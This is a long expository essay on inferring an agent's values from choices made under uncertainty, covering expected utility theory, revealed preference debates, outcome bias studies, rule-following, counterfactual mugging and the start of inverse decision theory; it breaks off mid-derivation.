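# What choices made under uncertainty reveal about an agent's values

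## Choices, beliefs and values: the basic model

Decision theory, economics and philosophy all study how to infer what an agent values, and how much, from its choices. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. If the agent knows what each option will bring, the inference looks easy. Someone who takes an apple over a pear seems to like apples more. But a patient who agrees to an operation, or a government that stockpiles a vaccine, acts without knowing what will follow. The choice then depends on how likely the agent thinks each result is as well as on how much it values that result. The standard tool for analyzing such choices is expected utility theory, which took its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s.

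A woman leaving home has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Decision theorists describe her situation in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something she can do, such as taking the umbrella or leaving it. A state is an unknown fact that affects the result, here whether it rains. An outcome is the result of an act in a given state. If she leaves the umbrella and it doesn't rain, she has her hands free (outcome A). If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it all day, whether or not it rains (outcome B). If she leaves it and it rains, she gets soaked (outcome C).

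Two sets of numbers complete the description. Each state has a probability, which measures how strongly she expects it, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

Suppose that she puts the chance of rain at 40% and that her utilities are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7, since it leads to B whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the theory predicts that she carries it. On a day when she puts the chance of rain at 20%, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 0.8 and she goes without, although her values have not changed. An observer has to work in the opposite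 direction, starting from her choice to carry the umbrella and trying to infer that her utility for B is 0.7.

### From a ranking to distances

Choices among guaranteed outcomes cannot supply that number. If someone offers her the three outcomes as sure things, she picks A over B and B over C. The utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 fit those choices, but so do 1, 0.01 and 0, or 500, 499 and 3. Any numbers in the right order fit, so the observer learns how she ranks the outcomes but not the size of the gaps between them.

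Lotteries supply the gaps. A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities. Let the observer set A at 1 and C at 0, and offer her a choice between B for sure and a 50% chance of A, with C otherwise. She takes B, so B is worth more than 0.5 to her. He raises the chance of A to 90% and she takes the lottery, so B is worth less than 0.9. At 60% she goes back to B, and at 80% she takes the lottery again. At 70% she finds the two options equally good, and therefore

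u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Decision theorists call this procedure the standard gamble. Going from being soaked to carrying an umbrella is a step of 0.7, and going from carrying an umbrella to walking with free hands is a step of 0.3, so the first step counts two and a third times as much as the second in her choices among lotteries.

The observer picked the 1 and the 0 himself and could have picked other numbers. With A at 250 and C at 50, the same indifference puts B at 190. The gaps are now 140 and 60, which stand in the same proportion as before, much as a temperature interval keeps its relative size when one converts Celsius into Fahrenheit. Ratios of the utilities themselves do not survive the change: A is about 1.43 times B on the original scale and 1.32 times B on the new one. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, note that most economists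 would regard a statement such as "this is twice as good for her as that" as meaningless for this reason, and that many would also refuse to compare such utilities between people. The freedom has limits, though. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which preserves the ranking but implies that she should be indifferent at a 49% chance of A, and she is not. (Whether the gaps measure how strongly she values the outcomes, or partly how she feels about gambling, is a separate dispute.)

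### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The standard gamble works only if the agent treats lotteries in an orderly way. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how orderly in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In its usual modern form their theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
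- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers L to M still prefers "L on heads, N on tails" to "M on heads, N on tails", whatever N may be, and the same holds for chances other than one half.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique except for its scale and zero point, so if u fits the agent's preferences, the assignments that fit are exactly those of the form a × u + b, with a greater than zero.

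The umbrella example illustrates the proof. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any intermediate outcome and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, as it is between B and a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C. By independence, the observer can replace any outcome in a larger lottery with its matching gamble without changing how good the lottery is to the agent. Take a lottery with a 50% chance of B, a 30% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Replacing B with its matching gamble makes the total chance of A 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.65, and the chance of C 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

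The theorem requires only that the woman choose as if she were calculating expected utilities, not that she actually calculate them. People do break the axioms, particularly independence, and no utilities of this kind exist for an agent that breaks them.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

In the standard gamble, the observer states the chances. The woman on the doorstep has to estimate the chance of rain herself, and the observer can see neither her estimate nor how much she dislikes rain. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with preferences among acts, where an act is a list of the outcome in each state, with no probabilities attached. From seven axioms on those preferences, he derived a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, such that the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility.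 The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, which may differ from the forecast.

Choices between bets can reveal a belief. Suppose the woman can choose between winning £50 if it rains and winning £50 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. With 30 red balls in the urn she bets on rain, with 50 she bets on the urn, and with 40 she is indifferent. Her probability of rain is then 0.4. Because the prize is the same in both bets, how much she values money does not affect her choice, provided that £50 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. Savage's theory assumes that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Where that assumption fails, an observer may infer the wrong beliefs from her bets.

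In 1926, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had already sketched a way to measure both quantities. He looked for a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin in the next room landed heads. If she prefers A to C, but is indifferent between "A if heads, C if tails" and "C if heads, A if tails", she must believe in heads to degree one half. An observer can then use the coin to compare differences in value. Suppose she is also indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", where D is a fourth outcome. Since she considers heads and tails equally likely, u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a scale of value with equal steps.

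With the utilities in hand, Ramsey could run the standard gamble backwards. If the agent is indifferent between B for sure and "A if q is true, C if it is false", her degree of belief in q is

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

For the woman with the umbrella this comes to 0.7, so on a morning when she is indifferent about carrying it, she must think a dry day 70% likely. When the observer knew the probability, he used the same indifference to infer her utility for B. When he knows the utility, he can use it to infer her probability. If he knows neither, he cannot infer both from this one choice.

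### What "reveal" means

Economists call a preference that they attribute to an agent based on its choices a revealed preference. Economists and philosophers disagree about what such choices reveal. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which degrees of belief and utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. A strict behaviourist takes those preferences to be patterns of choice, so that an agent prefers B to C if it does, or would, choose B when it could have C. A mentalist takes a preference to be a state of the agent's mind that helps cause the choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for example, takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, which is a judgement of which option is better given everything that matters to the agent.

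The behaviourist programme goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that economists of the time widely thought utility unmeasurable, and that Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone, without utility. His successors did nearly the reverse by constructing utility functions from choice data. Samuelson did not claim that choices show what is good for people. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman 2021) quotes a passage from the 1938 paper in which he denied that his argument had any bearing on welfare.

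The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer revived the programme in its strictest form. Dietrich and List find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005): that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as maximising some quantity.

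Dietrich and List reject all of them. They argue that sciences keep acquiring new kinds of evidence, and that economics has no reason to bar itself from using what people say. A theory can also be about something other than its evidence, as when an archaeologist uses pots to study the society that used them. Whether people maximise anything is for research to settle. They defend mentalism on the grounds that scientists normally accept as real whatever their best theories require, so economists should accept the preferences and beliefs in their theories as real. This will not persuade anyone who regards unobservable entities in science generally as useful fictions, but a behaviourist who believes in electrons and not in preferences has to justify the difference. According to *How mindless is standard economics really?*, standard economics already relies on evidence other than choice, because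 some of its content cannot be revealed by any general choice procedure.

The best case for behaviourism, which Thoma (2021) makes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, rests on generality rather than on doubts about the mind. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and researchers have applied the same formal theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that makes no assumptions about the mechanism behind choices covers all of these cases, provided that the choices are consistent. Beck replies that mentalism can be just as general. On the functionalist view, which Dietrich and List share, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so very different mechanisms can amount to the same preference.

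Thoma anticipates the reply and answers it with an example. She drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking of "coffee" and "tea" cannot cover both days. The options have to be described in more detail, as something like "coffee, on a day with no meeting, with plenty left in the jar". She argues that people ordinarily just want coffee, or want to be calm, and that the elaborate preferences of decision theory need not correspond to anything in their heads. Beck objects that a functionalist need not model preferences on ordinary desires. The whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings could count as the preference, even if she is never aware of most of it.

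The mentalists' best argument is that an observer can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the agent believed. Beck borrows a case from Thoma in which Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who equates preference with choice has to conclude that Sam prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful, and will wrongly expect him to do it again.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point but defends a qualified version of the theory. Preference is still a pattern of choice, but the observer must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them. The description must also include any feature that the agent perceives and whose presence or absence would change her choice. On this account, Sam chose what he took to be avocado. Beck replies that such features change the choice because the agent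 cares about them, so an observer who has identified them has identified her motives. Thoma's rule refers only to beliefs and choices, and a behaviourist can apply it without any theory of motives, but Beck seems right that both sides would look for the same facts. For inferring values, Thoma's concession matters more than this disagreement, because even her defence of revealed preference requires the observer to know something about what the agent believed.

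Another argument against identifying preference with choice is that if preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice, because nothing causes itself. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, replies that a standing disposition to choose in a certain way can cause particular choices. She also argues that the disposition can explain those choices better than a psychological state does when several different mechanisms would produce the same disposition. She makes this second claim conditional on the general view that a property which many mechanisms can realise sometimes explains more than any one of them.

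### Prediction in changed circumstances

Both camps can test an attributed value by using it to make predictions. If the observer has found something the agent really values, he should be able to predict what the agent will do when it has other options or better information, or expects other people to behave differently. Economists already rely on this. According to Beck, they estimate a utility function from the choices they have seen and use it to predict choices they have not seen.

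In his variation on the coffee example, the observer watches Thoma only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea then fits every observation. It fails on the first morning with a meeting, and the observer could not have predicted this from more observations of days without meetings.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen illustrates the same problem with a dinner guest choosing an apple. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small ones, he takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices, even though the guest is only being polite. Dietrich and List point out that several explanations fit his choices equally well. For instance, he may be following a rule of manners, or he may want his host's approval. They argue that such explanations can still differ in what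 they imply about unobserved situations and about what the guest would say if he answered truthfully. If he could choose unseen, with no one waiting for the fruit he leaves, he should take the large apple if he only wanted approval, but might still leave it if he follows the rule for its own sake.

The test can also reveal when an observer has mistaken a lack of alternatives for a preference. Edelman describes a woman who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. He writes that, if anything, she prefers a better situation, though her choice might suggest that she likes the work. If another job comes up at the same wage, an observer who thinks she likes the work should expect her to stay, while one who thinks she took it out of concern for her children should expect her to be willing to leave.

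With numbers, the test can separate a value from a belief. Suppose a neighbour leaves his umbrella at home on a morning when the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain. He may mind carrying it more than the woman does, so that B has a utility of only 0.5 for him. Leaving it is then worth 0.6 to him and carrying it 0.5. Or he may have the same utilities as she does but have missed the forecast and think rain only 10% likely, in which case leaving it is worth 0.9 and carrying it 0.7. Either account explains his choice. If he then hears the forecast and believes it, under the first account he still goes without the umbrella. Under the second he turns back for it, because leaving it is now worth only 0.6 to him and carrying it is still worth 0.7.

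The agent's values and beliefs are two of the four things that produce a choice. The third is its risk attitude, meaning how it treats the spread of possible outcomes as distinct from how much it values each one. Going without an umbrella is a gamble, unlike carrying one, and the neighbour may simply enjoy the gamble. The fourth is error. He may have read 40% as 4%, or forgotten the umbrella in the hall. The expected utility formula has separate terms only for values and beliefs. It folds risk attitude into the utilities and leaves out error. A reviewer of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* explains that the assumption that the agent is rational connects behaviour to mental states nobody can inspect directly. If the neighbour misread the forecast but the observer assumes he read it correctly, the formula will put his utility for carrying an umbrella at 0.6 or less, even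 if it is really higher.

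## Judging a choice by what the agent knew, not by how it turned out

Suppose the neighbour who left his umbrella at home gets soaked. He didn't know whether it would rain when he left, and he would have made the same choice on a morning that stayed dry, so an observer can't conclude from the result alone that he doesn't mind getting wet. To learn about his values, the observer first has to work out which options the neighbour thought he had when he left, how likely he considered each outcome, and how much he thought was at stake.

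Brian Tomasik's essay *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, on the site Reducing Suffering, gives a medical example. Bob, a doctor, must choose between two procedures for a patient. Procedure A causes 10 minutes of pain for certain. Procedure B causes no pain with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes of pain with probability 0.1, so its expected pain is two minutes. Bob chooses B, and the patient suffers for 20 minutes. Judged only by the result, Bob caused twice as much pain as he needed to, but on the information he had, he chose the procedure with a fifth of the expected pain.

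His choice supports a modest inference about his values. If no pain has a utility of 1 and twenty minutes of pain a utility of 0, procedure B has an expected utility of 0.9 for him. Since he prefers B to A, ten minutes of pain must have a utility below 0.9, so he considers ten minutes more than a tenth as bad as twenty. The observer can conclude this before the procedure starts and has no reason to revise it afterwards.

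Tomasik notes that the failure may give Bob a reason to revise his probabilities. Whether Bob decided well depends on whether 0.9 was a reasonable estimate. But to infer what Bob values, the observer needs the estimate Bob used, whether or not it was reasonable.

A well-meaning agent may choose an option that she knows is not the best. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She knows that A is not the best treatment, because one of the others would cure him, but she should still prescribe it. If John's death has a utility of 0 and a complete cure a utility of 1, B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5, while A's must be nearly 1 because the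 complaint is minor and the drug partly relieves it.

Jill's choice shows only that she prefers partial relief for John to an even chance of cure or death. If somebody tells her which drug is the cure, she will prescribe it. An observer who later learns that B was the cure might wrongly infer from John's partial relief that she didn't want to cure him. Feldman's *Actual Utility and the Move to Expected Utility* explains that cases like this one led some consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, to base their theory on expected rather than actual utility.

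### When the result adds no evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the argument exact. Let V and W be two hypotheses about an agent's values. After the observer has seen an act and its result, the odds of V against W are

odds before × P(act | V) / P(act | W) × P(result | act, V) / P(result | act, W).

The first fraction compares how likely an agent would be to choose this act under each hypothesis. The second compares how likely the result is under each, given that act. Bob's values influence which procedure he picks but not how the patient's body reacts to it. So if the observer knows exactly what Bob did and the true odds of each result, the second fraction equals 1, and the result doesn't change what the observer should believe about Bob's values.

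*Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a girl, Mariko, whose family lives by fishing. The others would leave the fish to suffocate, so she volunteers to kill them by ikejime, a method that destroys the brain as quickly as possible. In 1% of cases she misses, and the fish flops about for a minute, perhaps in more pain than if she had not tried. Tomasik gives suffocation a value of 0, a clean kill +1 and a miss −1, so Mariko's method averages 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 per fish.

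Now imagine an observer who knows nothing about Mariko. He considers it equally likely that she cares about the fish and always tries to kill them humanely, or that she is indifferent and never tries. He walks past the boat and sees one fish suffering on the deck. If she cares, he had a 1% chance of seeing this, and if she is indifferent he was certain to see it. The probability that she cares falls to

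(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.01.

He has reasoned correctly from what he saw but is now 99% sure of something false. If he had arrived a minute earlier and watched her strike at the brain and miss, he would have known from the attempt alone that she cared, because he assumes an indifferent person never tries.

The same is true when the attempt is weaker evidence. Suppose indifferent people also use ikejime on a fifth of their fish, perhaps because some buyers pay more for them. Seeing Mariko attempt it then raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Because one attempt in a hundred fails whatever the motive, the probability is still 83% after a miss.

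### When the result is evidence

Observers rarely see the whole of an act. They may know that a surgeon operated without knowing whether she checked the scans or hurried the last stitches. Suppose that careful surgeons lose 2% of their patients in a certain operation and careless ones lose 6%. An observer who thought a surgeon equally likely to be careful or careless, and who then hears that a patient died, should put the probability that she is careful at

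0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 25%.

If the patient had survived, the probability that the surgeon was careful would have risen only to 51%, since nearly all patients survive with either kind of surgeon. A single death is fairly strong evidence that she was not careful, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that she was careful and had bad luck. Her record over hundreds of operations would be much better evidence of whether she is careful.

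Tomasik's earlier essay applies this reasoning to two drivers who speed through a red light, one of whom hits a child. The collision is some evidence that the driver who hit the child was more reckless and deserves more blame, because she may not have looked at the street while the other driver did. The essay also gives a reason for punishing her more that doesn't depend on her character. If the penalty were the same with or without a collision, a driver who had already decided to run the light would have less reason to avoid hitting anyone.

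An agent's knowledge can be as hard to observe as her care. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) separate information that only the decision-maker has from information she shares with whoever judges her. When a patient dies, a judge who doesn't know what the surgeon knew may reasonably suspect that the risk was high and that the surgeon was aware of it. But Baron and Hershey add that a judge can learn nothing about the decision-maker's utilities from the outcome.

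This is right if the judge knows both the decision and the probabilities behind it, but it is too strong as a general rule. The suffering fish did lower the probability that Mariko cared, because the observer had not seen what she did. A result can also be evidence about an agent's utilities because it is evidence about her beliefs. Suppose a surgeon has operated, and the observer thinks it equally likely that she estimated the risk of death at 2% or at 20%, and would trust either estimate. If the patient dies, the observer should be 91% sure that she estimated 20%. If death has a utility of 0 and a successful operation a utility of 1, operating at a 2% risk shows only that she values the patient's life without the operation at less than 0.98, while operating at a 20% risk shows that she values it at less than 0.8. The death therefore gives the observer some reason to think that she considers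 the untreated condition bad.

Results can also be evidence of skill. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, in *Lucky or clever?* (2018), built a mathematical model of how people draw this inference and tested it on goalkeepers facing penalties. The goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots to one side 80% of the time and to the other side 20% of the time. An average goalkeeper relies on these percentages. A skilled one senses where this particular shot will go, and an unskilled one thinks he can sense it but tends to get it wrong. All three want to save the ball, so the observer has to infer only their skill. None of them is perfectly consistent. In the model, the probability that a goalkeeper jumps to a given side is proportional to exp(1.5 × r), where r is the reward he expects there, with 1 for a save and 0 for a goal. (For the unskilled type, r has the opposite sign to the true reward.)

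When the ball goes to the 20% side, an average goalkeeper has a 29% chance of jumping that way, a skilled one 82% and an unskilled one 18%. If the observer initially considers the three types equally likely, a save on that side raises the probability that the goalkeeper is skilled from 33% to 63%. A save on the 80% side raises it only to 48%, because an average goalkeeper would probably have made it too. The result matters because it shows where the ball went, and so whether the jump matched something that only a skilled goalkeeper could have known.

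The model then predicts credit and blame by assuming that people credit an agent for a success if they now expect him to do better in future, and blame him for a failure if they now expect him to do worse. A second term reflects whether a different choice would have changed the result. In the first experiment, 83 people recruited online judged either goalkeepers or game-show contestants who guessed which colour a spinner would land on. In both settings, people gave more blame for a failure when the choice had been unlikely to succeed. They gave a goalkeeper more credit for saving an unlikely shot than a likely one, but a contestant less credit for guessing an unlikely colour, presumably because few people believe that anyone can predict where a spinner will stop.

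In another experiment, 41 participants judged gardeners who had chosen between a fertiliser with a 70% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 30% chance. The researchers also revealed what the other fertiliser would have done. According to the model, if neither would have worked, the dead flower should not make the gardener more likely to be bad than skilled. Participants still tended to judge the gardener bad. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected a skilled gardener to make flowers grow with any fertiliser. Participants may instead have simply blamed the gardener for the dead flower.

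### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias, the tendency to let results affect our judgement of a decision even when we already know everything relevant about it. In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 descriptions of medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Some descriptions differed only in whether the operation succeeded or killed the patient.

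| Decision | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a worthless test for an infection | Physician | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choice of test, which indicated disease A | Physician | −0.07 | −1.30 |
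| Choice of test, which indicated disease B | Physician | −0.22 | −1.35 |

On average, success raised the rating by 0.70. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest. Each participant saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether the result should have mattered. Seven said no, though they had shown the bias themselves, and one was unsure.

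The third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which largely removes the objection that participants didn't believe the descriptions. In the medical cases, a participant might have suspected that the physician had overlooked a warning sign, since real physicians know more than one death rate. In the gambling case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even results that never happened affected the ratings. When he took the $200, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

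In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician had no further information and did not perform the surgery. They also left out the ratings of anyone who thought results should count. The bias remained but was small, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale for the decision and 3.4 points on a 100-point scale for the physician's competence.

In the fifth experiment, students trusted a worse decision-maker more because she had been lucky. Students in a class on decision-making imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the mystery deck had an unknown proportion of red cards. The classmate drew from one deck and then switched to the other, and won both times or lost both times. When she started with the mystery deck, switching after a red card was a mistake, because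 if all proportions seemed equally likely at first, the red card raised the chance of another red from that deck from a half to two thirds. Switching after a black card was right. Yet when she won, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 when the surgery succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. This gap was larger than in the 1988 original, but the two are hard to compare because the design changed. Neither version of the experiment included people who weren't told the outcome, so it is unclear how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.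 FORRT's replication atlas, in the entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists the 2023 study as the only replication of the 1988 paper, and as successful.

The replication also casts doubt on the idea that people know the outcome shouldn't count but let it sway them by mistake. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether it should count, most thought it should, and only 44 leaned the other way. Those 44 still gave higher ratings after success (a mean of 1.71) than after failure (0.96). Some of the others may have reasonably inferred from a death that the physician had missed something. The difference between success and failure was 1.36 points when the physician decided and 0.86 when the patient did, which fits that explanation, since a patient has less expert knowledge to ignore. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears in judgements about a roulette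 wheel.

Outcome bias can also distort the choices an observer uses to infer values. In *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), Lewis and Simmons argue that people expect to feel better about having paid a cost if they then succeed, even when paying it made no difference. This implies that people will pay more to improve a chance that is already good, and Lewis and Simmons found that they do. In one of their illustrations, someone pays $2.60 to raise the chance of winning $10 from 80% to 90%, but only $1.20 to raise it from 10% to 20%. Each payment buys ten percentage points, so an observer who ignored the bias would infer from the first that the prize was worth $26 to her and from the second that it was worth $12.

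### When to judge by results

Tomasik compares judging by results to a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries various actions, keeps a running average of the reward from each, and comes to prefer the one with the highest average. A learner in Mariko's position would find that ikejime averages about 0.98 and suffocation 0, so it would keep using ikejime despite the occasional miss, without being told the odds. This works if the learner gets enough attempts and the rewards reflect what matters.

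He contrasts this with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, one more chicken spends its life suffering on a factory farm, and if it lands tails, two fewer do. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so someone who wants to reduce suffering should keep tossing, even after several heads in a row. She already knows the odds, so learning from the results would only add noise. If she were less sure that the coin was fair, a long run of heads should make her doubt it.

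Tomasik recommends judging by results for small actions that people repeat often, where failure does little harm and calculating the odds isn't worthwhile. He recommends judging by expectations when people have strong prior knowledge, when they can try only once or a few times (especially if failure would be disastrous), or when their feelings about results are a poor guide to expected value. For example, if each coin toss either harms one chicken or spares two, someone who feels worse about the harm than good about the sparing may stop tossing, even though tossing has positive expected value. The Cuban missile crisis was a case where nobody could learn the right policy through repetition, and Tomasik mentions Noam Chomsky's argument that the leaders who brought it about deserve blame because nuclear war was a likely consequence, even though it didn't happen.

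One weakness of judging by expectations is that people can adjust their beliefs until the option they wanted comes out best, which Tomasik calls cheating. A surgeon who wanted to operate may persuade herself that the risk of death was 2%. An observer who believes her will think her more cautious than she is, and a patient's death is one of the few pieces of evidence she can't adjust. Baron and Hershey likewise consider results most useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew.

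Tomasik's advice is about how to learn and whom to praise, but most of it also applies to inferring values. Judging by results is a mistake in the roulette experiment, where participants knew the odds and saw the choice, but it is reasonable in the case of the driver who hit a child, because nobody saw whether she looked.

### Choices that follow a rule

All of this assumes that the agent considered the act individually, but sometimes the agent is applying a rule. In *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality* (2008), the economist Robert Aumann argues that people generally do not maximise utility in each act. They follow rules that serve them well on average in the situations where they usually apply them, and they follow these rules even in some cases where breaking them would be better.

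One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say £100, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept £10, but people often reject such offers. An observer who considers the rejection in isolation sees someone who gave up £10 to deprive a stranger of £90, and may conclude that she is spiteful.

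In ordinary life, however, people meet again and hear about one another. Suppose that proposers offer £10 to a responder who is known to accept any offer. If she is known to refuse low offers, they offer her £40 nine times out of ten and £10 the tenth time, which she turns down. She then averages £36 per encounter instead of £10. The observer happened to watch the tenth encounter. On Aumann's account, she may go on rejecting low offers in an anonymous laboratory game that she will play only once, where refusing them no longer benefits her.

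Rule-rationality can explain too much, since someone can invent a rule to justify almost any act that leaves the agent worse off. The explanation is only as good as the evidence that the rule benefits the agent in the situations she usually meets. The observer can also check what the agent does when she understands that the rule no longer benefits her. If the responder realises that nobody will ever learn of her answer and then takes the £10, she probably refused earlier offers to protect her reputation. If she still refuses, she may dislike unfair divisions for their own sake, or she may be following a habit that she would drop on reflection, which would make the refusal a mistake. The rule may also work by making her angry, in which case she does want the proposer to get nothing, at least for the moment.

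Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov posed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, is harder to settle. A being that predicts people's choices very accurately tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She knows all this and trusts the being. The coin has landed tails, and she must decide whether to pay.

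Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing gains nothing. The prediction need not be perfect. If the being is right with probability p about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy whenever p is above 50.5%.

An observer who sees only the payment misses the $10,000 that she would have received if the coin had landed heads. If he lists her options as "lose $100" and "lose nothing", he has to conclude that she wanted the being to have her money, doesn't care about money, or is confused. He may then expect her to hand $100 to the next stranger who asks, even though she may value money as much as anyone.

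Those who deny that paying is rational point out that she knows the coin landed tails, that the $10,000 is out of reach, and that paying will only make her poorer. They conclude that, judged by what she knew when she acted, she should refuse. Causal decision theory, on which agents should consider what their acts will bring about, supports refusing. So does evidential decision theory, on which agents should consider what their acts are evidence for, provided that she takes account of the result of the toss.

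Defenders of paying, such as proponents of updateless decision theory, reply that she should follow the policy that looked best before the toss, since agents who do so end up richer on average. Opponents can agree that, if she gets the chance beforehand, she should bind herself to pay, but they deny that this makes the payment itself rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. On that view, the disposition to pay may be worth having even though each payment is a mistake.

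An observer can learn her values without settling this dispute, but he has to find out whether she was choosing an act or a policy. He could offer her the same game without the prize for heads. She will keep her $100 if she had been following the policy for its expected gain, but she will pay again if she wanted the being to have the money.

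## Working out trade-offs from decision thresholds

Bob's choice between two medical procedures showed only that he considered ten minutes of pain more than a tenth as bad as twenty. An observer can learn much more by watching an agent make many decisions of the same kind. For example, an emergency room doctor repeatedly has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She can err by treating a patient who isn't having one (a false alarm) or by failing to treat a patient who is (a miss). How readily she treats depends on how bad she considers a miss compared with a false alarm, so an observer who knows each patient's probability of a heart attack can infer that comparison from her decisions.

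Statisticians call this inverse decision theory. *Inverse Decision Theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) introduced the method and applied it to cervical cancer screening. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), the source of the heart-attack example, showed when the method succeeds and how many decisions the observer needs.

### The threshold rule

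Let the cost of a false alarm be c and the cost of a miss 1 − c, where a cost is a loss of utility. Suppose the doctor thinks a patient has probability q of having a heart attack. Treating him is an error only if he isn't having one, and leaving him untreated is an error only if he is, so

expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

expected cost of not treating = q × (1 − c).

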